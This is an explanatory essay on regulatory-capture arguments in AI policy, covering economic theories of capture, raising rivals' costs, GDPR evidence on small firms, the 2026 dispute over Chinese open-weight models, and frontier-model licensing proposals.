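# Regulatory Capture Arguments in AI Policy: Industry Calls for Tariffs and Restrictions on Foreign or New Competitors

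## What regulatory capture means, and who competes in AI

In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an AI model that scored close to the best American ones and cost much less to use. Officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese models. Such restrictions could lock in the dominance of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading American laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

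Sacks alleged regulatory capture, in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Critics make the same charge when AI companies ask for safety rules, licences or limits on trade. The companies answer that the risks are real and that the rules would fall mainly on themselves, and their defenders add that opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Whether a particular charge is right depends on what counts as capture and who gains from the rule in question.

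### From ageing agencies to acquired regulation

People suspected regulatory capture before the term existed. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the federal commission that supervised railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would increasingly adopt the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture.

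In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein turned this kind of prediction into a general theory. He argued that a regulatory commission goes through four phases: gestation, youth, a maturity in which it loses its vitality, and an old age of debility and decline. The legal scholar Richard Posner thinks this biological picture is misleading. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner (2014) argues that agencies do not simply wear out, and that in the cases Bernstein had in mind, the regulated firms attacked the agency and won.

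In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which mainly serves that industry from the design stage on. The state can coerce, which no private firm can, and Stigler listed four things an industry may want from that power: cash; control over the entry of new rivals, including through protective tariffs; measures against substitutes for its product, as butter producers wanted against margarine, or in favour of products that go with it; and prices fixed by the government.

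Stigler argued that industries often prefer barriers to cash subsidies because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. US oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased refiners just as well if they had not had to share it with new refiners. Stigler thought voters would reject such a scheme if they could vote on it directly, but holding a vote on every issue would be prohibitively expensive, so they leave decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

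Stigler's statistical case concerned limits on truck weight, which every US state had by the early 1930s. Railroads had reason to want tight limits where trucks competed with them, which was mostly on short hauls. The limits were tighter in states with short average rail hauls, and looser in states where many farmers owned trucks and in states with good roads. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. But a legislature serving the public would also have considered road quality, so the figures fit a mixture of motives at least as well as they fit railroad influence alone.

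Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article, even though readers now identify the two. The article's boldest words, "as a rule", have also drawn the most criticism, and a commentary in ProMarket lists them first among its weaknesses, as an overclaim. Sam Peltzman, another economist in Stigler's tradition, later offered a less absolute version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Rules that do good on balance can still suppress competition. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can bear the expense more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs drove many smaller banks out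 of business. When a rule raises competitors' costs more than a firm's own, the firm can gain from what economists call raising rivals' costs, even if it didn't ask for the rule.

### A stricter definition

Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this approach because almost any rule redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. Their definition of capture, given above, requires that the industry intended to push policy away from the public interest and acted to do so, so showing that it benefited or had a motive is not enough.

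Their definition covers legislation as well as the work of agencies. Posner uses the term more narrowly, for firms that subvert an agency, and excludes laws that a legislature intended to protect existing firms from new entrants. The difference matters for AI because much of the dispute is about proposed statutes and executive orders. Most of these could not count as capture under Posner's definition. They could under the broader one, but only if policy changes, so a request alone does not qualify. The framework for reviewing new models that the White House settled on in August 2026 did not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and the question of Chinese models was still under separate negotiation. At that point, the critics of July could complain of attempted capture at most.

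"Public interest" is the weak point in any such definition of capture. Engstrom (2013) remarks that virtually any policy position can pass as a service to the public. If "public interest" is defined loosely enough, a debate about capture has little substance. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for a drug regulator with a century of law behind it, but it helps much less when the dispute is over what the first statute should contain.

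Capture can also be strong or weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the rule and the agency completely replaced. An example would be a rule that blocked all entry into an industry and left consumers worse off on balance. Under weak capture, special interests reduce a regulation's benefits, but the public still benefits overall. The distinction depends on results, not motives, so a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry could still count as weakly captured if it benefited the public overall. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that a large AI developer shaped a testing requirement for its own convenience would be a reason to amend the requirement, but not enough reason to abolish it.

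Stigler and earlier writers worried about entry-barrier capture, in which firms add or shape rules to make it harder for rivals to enter or compete. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In corrosive capture, firms instead weaken, delay or prevent rules they dislike. Carpenter and Moss think this kind accounts for most of the alarm about capture in recent decades. Their examples include rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking regulators exempted the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws. They also suggest that firms can unite behind deregulation more easily than behind entry barriers, because lower costs help the whole industry while a barrier helps some firms and harms others.

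AI companies and investors face accusations of both kinds. Sacks's charge against the large laboratories describes entry-barrier capture, while the charge that investors or technology companies are spending money to stop safety laws describes corrosive capture. Both charges could be true, even of a single company acting on different bills.

### Lobbying, rent-seeking, protectionism, and bootleggers and Baptists

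Lobbying, rent-seeking and protectionism are often confused with capture. Lobbying is any attempt to persuade officials, and it can serve the public too. Airlines lobbied for federal subsidies to airports, and travellers may well have benefited. Rent-seeking is the pursuit of income through political favour instead of through better or cheaper products, and it can happen without a regulator. US airlines collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, and an airline could receive them without carrying mail. Protectionism shields domestic producers from foreign ones, as the oil quotas did. A government may adopt it for its own reasons, such as defence or votes, and it is capture only if the industry steered policy that way against the public interest.

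The last idea comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid that the reviewers would succeed in removing them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also want them because they remove legal competition for one day a week. Yandle expected such coalitions to do best where the public has a genuine worry and the proposed remedy also moves money from one group to another.

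The theory is compatible with the Baptists being right about alcohol. It is a reason to examine the details of a rule closely, since bootleggers usually profit from those details. In AI, the roles are harder to separate than in Yandle's example, because the same company can believe that a technology is dangerous and stand to profit from the remedy.

### Models, weights and compute

A large language model produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, called a token. What it learns in training is held in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer's service or an approved partner. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that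 developers everywhere could use, copy, modify and distribute Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights. Strictly, an "open source" model also comes with its code and training data, but people often use the term for open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, notes that most models described as open release only the weights.

The difference affects regulation because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model but can't control weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models, concedes this.

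Compute is the calculation that training and running a model require. Most of it happens on chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs, and developers run thousands of them in parallel to train a large model. Luong puts the training of Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at 5 × 10^26 operations, and that of Qwen3-Max, from China's Alibaba, at 1.5 × 10^25, about a thirtieth as much. Some laws set a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, and apply a rule only to models trained with more than that. On Luong's figures, that threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Qwen3-Max.

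Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Their lead is expensive, and others can narrow it, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Competition was already close before Kimi K3. In January 2026, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on an index of benchmarks, and a million tokens cost $1.20 from Moonshot and $4.81 from OpenAI.

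### How each kind of company earns its money

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. They can charge for each query because nobody else holds the weights. A free model of similar quality threatens that business. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that a victory for open models could turn AI into something like a commodity and squeeze both companies' margins. Limits on Chinese open-weight models or on distillation would therefore help them, as would expensive compliance duties if smaller rivals had to meet them too. Reviews before release would hurt them, since a company that depends on selling the newest model loses money with every week of delay. OpenAI does not fit the closed-model category perfectly, because it released some open-weight models in 2025.

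Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains from every additional model that people want to run, whoever made it. It also has a reason to favour open models in particular. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are large customers that are trying to depend on Nvidia less, partly by building their own chips, so users of open models could become its main market over time. Export controls, which require government permission to send a product or technology abroad, directly reduce Nvidia's sales. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Kimi K3 is free to download, but a model of that size needs a data centre, and many users will lease one from a cloud company. Restrictions on open models would cost such companies part of that business.

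Companies that give model weights away need to earn money elsewhere. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, released its Llama models openly with some restrictions, though Luong cites reports from 2025 that it might keep a new flagship model closed. Google publishes some open models but sells mostly closed ones. Alibaba, one of the Chinese laboratories, also runs a cloud business, which can gain customers even from a competitor's free model. It announced, for example, that its own chips could run Kimi K3. Chinese developers also sell access to their models at low prices, and the state helps them. Luong describes subsidies for users of models and provincial offers to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Open-weight developers are most threatened by rules that hold them responsible for a model after release, when they can no longer change it. Chinese developers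 also face export controls on chips and the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American items only under licence. Z.ai, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, has been on the list since January 2025.

Startups that build products on other companies' models want cheap models and several suppliers. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome. A ban on Chinese models would raise these startups' costs and strengthen their remaining suppliers.

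Investors' interests depend on which companies they have invested in. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* quotes Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark, who wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy has reason to prefer open models except "the big incumbents Anthropic and OpenAI". An investor in an incumbent, a firm already established in a market, would have different interests. Gurley's division also doesn't account for American companies that plan open models and compete with Chinese ones. Investors have valued one such company, Reflection AI, at $25 billion, though it had released no open models by the time of the Kimi K3 dispute. A ban that applied only to Chinese models would remove its strongest competitors along with OpenAI's.

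The open letter of July 24, 2026, which asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, is a rough check on how well these interests predict what companies say. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI also signed within days, against their apparent interest, though the letter does not mention China, so signing it committed them to little. Forlini suggests that OpenAI also feared officials deciding which models a company may sell. In June the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, and asked instead for limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation by Chinese companies,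 and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. The first two measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while the testing would apply to Anthropic as well.

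## The argument that safety rules protect the firms that ask for them

Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture nine months before the dispute over Kimi K3. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, wrote in an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reports that he also accused many people of "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity". Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch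 (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder.

Sacks did not explain how the strategy he described would hurt its victim, but other critics have. Many find the motive in a memo that leaked from Google in May 2023. In it, a Google engineer wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Outsiders were improving free models within weeks and on tiny budgets. If better models could not keep competitors out, the critics reason, the leading firms would need the government to do it.

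In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, described how that might work. Amodei had proposed letting the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller replied that Anthropic can afford the tests and the compliance staff but a ten-person startup cannot, so rules "calibrated to Anthropic's scale" are barriers to entry. He compared them to an approval process for generic medicines designed by the makers of the branded ones. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in the journal *AI & Society*, gives a similar warning. It says capture occurs when powerful organisations use regulation "to unjustly enrich themselves". Metcalf finds "enormous potential" for this in AI safety and argues for caution, a weaker claim than Sacks's charge that it is already under way.

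Together these critics make an argument with four premises:

1. The leading AI firms gain if something holds their rivals back.
2. The rule they ask for costs their rivals more than it costs them.
3. They influence whether officials adopt the rule and what it contains.
4. The resulting rule departs from what the public interest requires.

### What the leading firms gain

Few dispute that a firm does better when its rivals are weaker, and the leading AI firms have many rivals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites research finding that the technical lead passes among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street expects firms under this much pressure to seek relief from the government, as firms in other industries have done.

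Still, the premise oversimplifies a leading developer's interests. Startups are its customers as well as its possible competitors. Its most dangerous rivals are often the other leading developers, and a rule for frontier models binds them too. The engineer who wrote the Google memo wanted Google to work with open-source developers and benefit from their improvements, and he did not recommend regulation.

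Critics can answer that a small firm may not stay small. Miller points out that Anthropic was small not long ago, and open-weight models already compete with the leaders' products. The premise that leading firms have a motive to restrict smaller rivals therefore still holds, but it proves little, because it is true of every leading firm in every industry, whatever rule that firm asks for. Carpenter and Moss quote the novelist P. D. James on this kind of reasoning: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive."

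### Raising rivals' costs

The second premise has a formal theory behind it. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out when a firm can profit from a measure that raises its competitors' costs, even if the measure raises its own costs too. They developed the theory further in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986).

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of competitors, each too small to influence the price. The dominant firm can choose a measure that raises costs across the market, such as a higher union wage, an advertising race or a regulation. Each extra unit then costs the fringe more to produce, so the fringe produces less at any given price. Some of its customers turn to the dominant firm, which can then charge more for the quantity it already sells. The measure also raises the dominant firm's own average cost, so it is profitable if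 the price the firm can charge for its original output rises by more than that cost.

The size of the price rise depends on the dominant firm's market share (*s*) and on two elasticities. One is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1% (*d*), and the other is the percentage by which the fringe expands its output (*f*). For a small measure, and with the dominant firm's output unchanged:

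price rise = rise in the fringe's marginal cost ÷ (1 + *d* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, *d* is 1 and *f* is 2, so the divisor is 2. A rule that adds $1 to the fringe's cost per unit then raises the price by 50 cents, and the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than that. If the dominant firm had 90% of the market, the divisor would be 6 and the price would rise by only about 17 cents, because the fringe would supply too little for its costs to affect the price much.

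Raising rivals' costs has advantages over selling below cost to ruin them. The dominant firm does not have to lose money first, and it can profit even if its rivals stay in business. In one American case, a large coal producer allegedly induced the miners' union to raise wages across the industry. The dominant producers relied more on machines, so higher wages hurt their small competitors more. Salop and Scheffman also note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. An AI developer that already runs extensive safety tests would be in this position if a law required all developers to run them.

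Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. Suppose also that a second version of the law exempts small firms.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost if the law covers both | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $5 million (25% of revenue) |
| Cost if small firms are exempt | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $0 |

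Under the first version, the small firm pays 500 times as large a share of its revenue as the large firm does. The large firm would recover its cost by raising prices 0.05%, which is about a quarter of a cent on a million tokens at $4.81, OpenAI's price in January 2026.

But the price might not rise at all. The $5 million is a fixed cost, the same for ten customers as for ten thousand, so it gives a small firm that stays in business no reason to sell less. The large firm gains only if competitors close or never open. If one firm with $20 million in revenue closed, the large firm would need to win all of its customers and keep a quarter of what they paid as profit to recover the $5 million. The large firm could profit from the law more easily if several competitors closed. It would gain most if the law stopped a company that would have grown into a serious rival, but such a company is very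 hard to find in any data because it never existed.

Under the second version, which resembles the exemptions in some state AI laws, the large firm still pays $5 million and the small firm pays nothing. Small firms have no reason to leave, so the price stays the same and the large firm is $5 million poorer. A company that asks for this version is not directly raising its small rivals' costs.

A rule that exempts small firms might still raise their costs indirectly. A successful firm eventually loses its exemption as it grows. If that happened at $500 million in revenue, the firm would pay 1% of its revenue, 20 times the large firm's share but hardly ruinous. The effect on suppliers could be more serious. Miller argues that restrictions on open models would force commercial users to buy access from companies such as Anthropic. An exemption from testing is worth little to a startup if the free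 model it builds on disappears because nobody will pay to test it. Salop and Scheffman treat a more expensive input as a way to raise a rival's costs, so their model covers this case too.

Salop and Scheffman show that an equal cost increase for every firm can raise a whole industry's profits, because the price may rise by more than the average cost. Defenders' frequent reply that the leading firms would bear the rule's costs themselves is therefore incomplete. For profits to rise this way, new firms must be unable to enter, customers must have few alternatives, and the cost of producing an extra unit must rise by more than the average cost. AI developers do not seem to meet these conditions at present, because prices have fallen fast and free models are close competitors. They might meet them if a separate measure removed the free models from the market.

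### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how a technology law affects small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It limits how firms collect, share and use personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018, their software repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the number of ties between websites and vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites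 were more likely to keep the large vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared in the overall market. They lasted longer in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where concentration first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites' use of vendors had been growing for years, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting loss. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less careful about complying when they saw no enforcement. The researchers had no data on prices, so they could not check whether Google gained in the way Salop and Scheffman describe.

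Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used two databases of deals from January 2014 to April 2019 to study investment in young technology firms before and after GDPR enforcement began. They compared the change in the EU with the change in the United States so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. After enforcement began, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. For firms up to three years old, the fall was 30.3%, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%, according to *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021). The effects were largest in the first six months, but some persisted into 2019.

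This decline may have come partly from investors' unfamiliarity with the law, not only from its cost to startups. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separated the investors by location. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Joint deals between American and European investors became about 37% more likely, mostly with Europeans in the lead. Distant investors apparently found the new law harder to judge and relied on local partners.

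These results apply only partly to AI. The GDPR covers small firms as well as large ones, so the investment studies are a better guide to broad AI laws than to rules for a few frontier developers. The studies also suggest that vagueness itself discourages investment, because investors could not tell which products complied. A precise AI rule might therefore do less damage than a vague one with the same compliance cost. Jia, Jin and Wagman warn that their findings are difficult to generalise even to other privacy laws. California's law, for example, lets firms collect data until the customer objects.

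The vendor study may be more relevant to frontier rules. Customers concentrated that market because websites kept the large vendors, perhaps for their better products or because they seemed legally safer. A bank or hospital could choose its AI supplier in the same way. Exempting small suppliers from a testing law would not remove this preference for large ones, and might strengthen it if buyers saw an official test as a mark of quality.

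None of these studies investigates whether Google or Facebook wanted the GDPR, so they cannot show capture.

### Influence over the rule

For most of their analysis, Salop and Scheffman assume that the dominant firm controls the measure that raises costs. In politics a firm has to persuade other people, and the critics' third premise is that AI companies can do so. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine information management. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and describe corporate capture of AI regulation as pervasive.

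This helps Sacks less than it might seem to. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared that influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. The first two would be corrosive capture, the opposite of what Sacks alleged. He also claimed that Anthropic was principally responsible for the wave of state bills, but R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures in a single year, and one company could hardly have been behind most of them. R Street also describes the safety advocates behind much of the concern about AI as a diverse community, and other technology companies were lobbying against some of the most prominent bills.

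A firm can still profit from the details of a bill it did not start. Legislators know less about AI systems than developers do and have to rely on developers' advice. R Street expects incumbents to use this advantage to write legal definitions that shift the burden onto other firms. Incumbents have also already paid for their lobbyists and contacts, while the founders of companies that don't exist yet have nobody to speak for them. This account of industry influence is plausible, but critics would still have to show that such influence shaped a particular definition in a particular law.

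The kind of regulator may also matter. Moss and Carpenter argue that the old picture, in which powerful incumbents buy barriers to entry, fits modern regulation less and less well. One reason is that regulators responsible for a single industry have become far less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental rules. A new agency that dealt only with AI would be closer to the older kind and would constantly work with the same few developers.

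### What the public interest requires

Even if the first three premises are true of a rule, the public may still need it, as Yandle's theory allows. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and noted that challengers to the leading firms were also asking governments to act.

Economics does not settle the matter either. Salop and Scheffman find that raising rivals' costs can increase or reduce overall welfare. It usually raises prices, which hurts customers, but it can lower them or shift production to a cheaper producer. They count the gains to buyers and sellers. An assessment of a safety rule would also have to count the accidents it prevents.

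Some critics reply that private arrangements would prevent those accidents at lower cost. R Street proposes relying on insurers, voluntary standards bodies and competing certifiers. A certifier that vouched for unsafe models would lose its credibility and then its customers. That could work well when the buyers are the people at risk, but it is less convincing when the victims are strangers, such as patients at a hospital hit by a model-assisted cyberattack. They have no contract with the developer and no say in which certifier it uses.

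Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI is. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes and cars. People who agree with him may accept a rule that leaves only a few developers in business, just as they accept that few companies are allowed to handle enriched uranium. Those who regard AI as ordinary software will see the same rule as a barrier to entry.

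Critics can still defend the fourth premise without settling that question. They can show that a different rule would provide the same safety at a lower cost to new firms, for example because the government would pay for small developers' tests. If so, the more expensive rule departs from the public interest however large the risk is. This argument has to address the details of the rule.

### What it takes to prove capture

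All four premises could be true of a company that sincerely believes in the rule it supports. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, since the company would lack the intent their definition requires. R Street uses the term more broadly. It grants that many safety advocates are sincere and that firms may share their concerns, but argues that the resulting rules do the same damage as rules industry lobbied for directly. If R Street is right about the damage, legislators should fix the rule regardless of intent. But its argument does not support Sacks's charge of a deliberate strategy.

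To prove capture, Carpenter and Moss require three things:

1. a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to explain a good part of the shift.

In AI, the first requirement means that critics should say what a good rule would achieve before they identify who profits from the actual one. They might claim that a testing law serves the public only if the tests detect dangerous abilities that developers would otherwise miss, at a cost smaller than the harm avoided. Others could then check that claim against test results, incident reports and compliance costs. If a critic says only that competition is good, or a company says only that safety is good, the claim is too general to check.

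Researchers could look for evidence of the second requirement by comparing successive drafts of a bill, or an agency's final rule with the one it first proposed, and asking whether each change made the policy better or worse by the standard they had already set. They might find a new definition that covers open-weight models but not closed ones, or a deadline only the largest developers can meet. For rules already in force, they could look at inspections and penalties.

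The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Lobbying records can show that a company tried to influence a bill, and wording that appears first in the company's submission and then in the law suggests that it succeeded. Evidence of intent would have to come from internal messages, former employees or officials, or a pattern of behaviour. For example, a company might support only those versions of a testing rule that its own products already satisfy. Researchers would also have to consider who else wanted the change. If safety researchers, unions and voters all demanded the same clause, the company's lobbying may have made no difference.

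Scholars have often skipped this last step. After large American firms had complied with a federal standard for cotton dust in workplaces, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American policy or broad public support could also explain this. One could draw the same inference about an AI developer that defends a law it already complies with, but the same alternative explanations apply.

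Hardly any case passes the whole test. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board came closest. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the firms they supervised. Even for the airlines, Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of action and intent elusive. They admit that researchers using such a high standard may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake. In AI, the most important evidence of intent would be in private company records, so a charge that fails the test may still be true.

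### Motives on both sides

Anthropic's defenders responded to Sacks mainly by disputing his account of its motives. Reid Hoffman, an investor and the co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly supported the company, and Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. A more basic reply is that Clark's claims about risk could be true even if he wrote his essay purely to help Anthropic's business.

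Motive matters when people have to take a company's word for something. If a developer reports alarming behaviour in a model that nobody outside the company can examine, its financial interest is a good reason to wait for independent tests. It also helps to check whether people held their views before they could profit from them. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accident risks in AI in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, so he is unlikely to have invented the fear for the company's benefit. The particular rules he now favours may still suit Anthropic, and a sincere belief can make that easier to overlook.

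The same scrutiny should apply to those who oppose rules. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and he complained that state laws damage startups, which venture capitalists invest in. Some defenders of regulation speak of "reverse regulatory capture", in which firms that want to avoid a rule accuse its supporters of capture. If such a campaign knowingly defeated a law that the public needed, that would be corrosive capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. But this claim would have to pass the same test, including proof of intent, and an investor's stake in a startup doesn't prove intent any more than Anthropic's stake in its own sales does.

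Critics of the large developers may object that blocking competitors is more harmful than fighting a needless rule, because the first makes customers pay more and the second saves them money. This objection assumes that the rule is needless. If the risk is real, a firm that avoids the rule leaves other people to bear the harm from accidents. The financial motive is also easier to establish for opponents of a rule than for supporters, because a company that defeats a rule usually saves the cost of complying with it, whereas a company that supports a rule binding on itself takes on that cost. The supporter profits from the effect on competition only if it gains more from its rivals' losses than the rule costs it.

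## Licences and mandatory testing before release

A rule burdens a leading developer's rivals more or less depending on what it makes them do. Proposals for frontier AI range from requiring developers to fill in a form to requiring them to ask the government's permission before training begins. The table shows what these proposals would require of a new company that wants to train and sell a large model.

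| Rule | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nothing | File basic facts about the model with an agency | Keep the entry up to date |
| Disclosure | Nothing | Publish a safety plan and the company's own test results | Report serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Nothing | Give an outside evaluator access, answer questions, wait for the results | Repeat the tests after major changes |
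| Power to block | Nothing | Complete any required tests, then release unless the government objects | Restrict or withdraw the model if the government orders it |
| Licence to develop | Apply, show that the company meets the standards, wait for approval | Usually pass tests as well | Pass inspections or lose the licence |

A company can register and publish documents on its own schedule, but testing makes it depend on an evaluator who may have a queue. The step from a blocking power to a licence is larger than it looks. A company that needs a licence can't start until the government acts, whereas under a blocking power it may release its model unless the government acts. An understaffed licensing agency therefore protects companies that already have licences. Stigler listed control over the entry of new rivals among the things industries want from the state, and a licence to develop is the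 only one of these rules that provides it directly.

Bills often combine several duties. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while its model remained available. Registration costs little, but a closed-model company's weights are its most valuable property, and some companies would hesitate to hand them over.

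### The licensing debate of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also asked for independent audits and safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication. He said that new laws should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. A week later, he and two colleagues proposed in an OpenAI post, *Governance of Superintelligence*, that developers below a significant capability threshold should need no licences or audits.

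Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* in the same month. The paper proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. Microsoft was one of the few companies that owned such data centres, so the data-centre licence would have suited it even if another company had built the model.

In July, 24 authors published *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities, think tanks and a law firm. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Company staff therefore helped to develop the idea of licensing,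 which fits the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. The author list doesn't show whether the companies persuaded the academics or the other way round.

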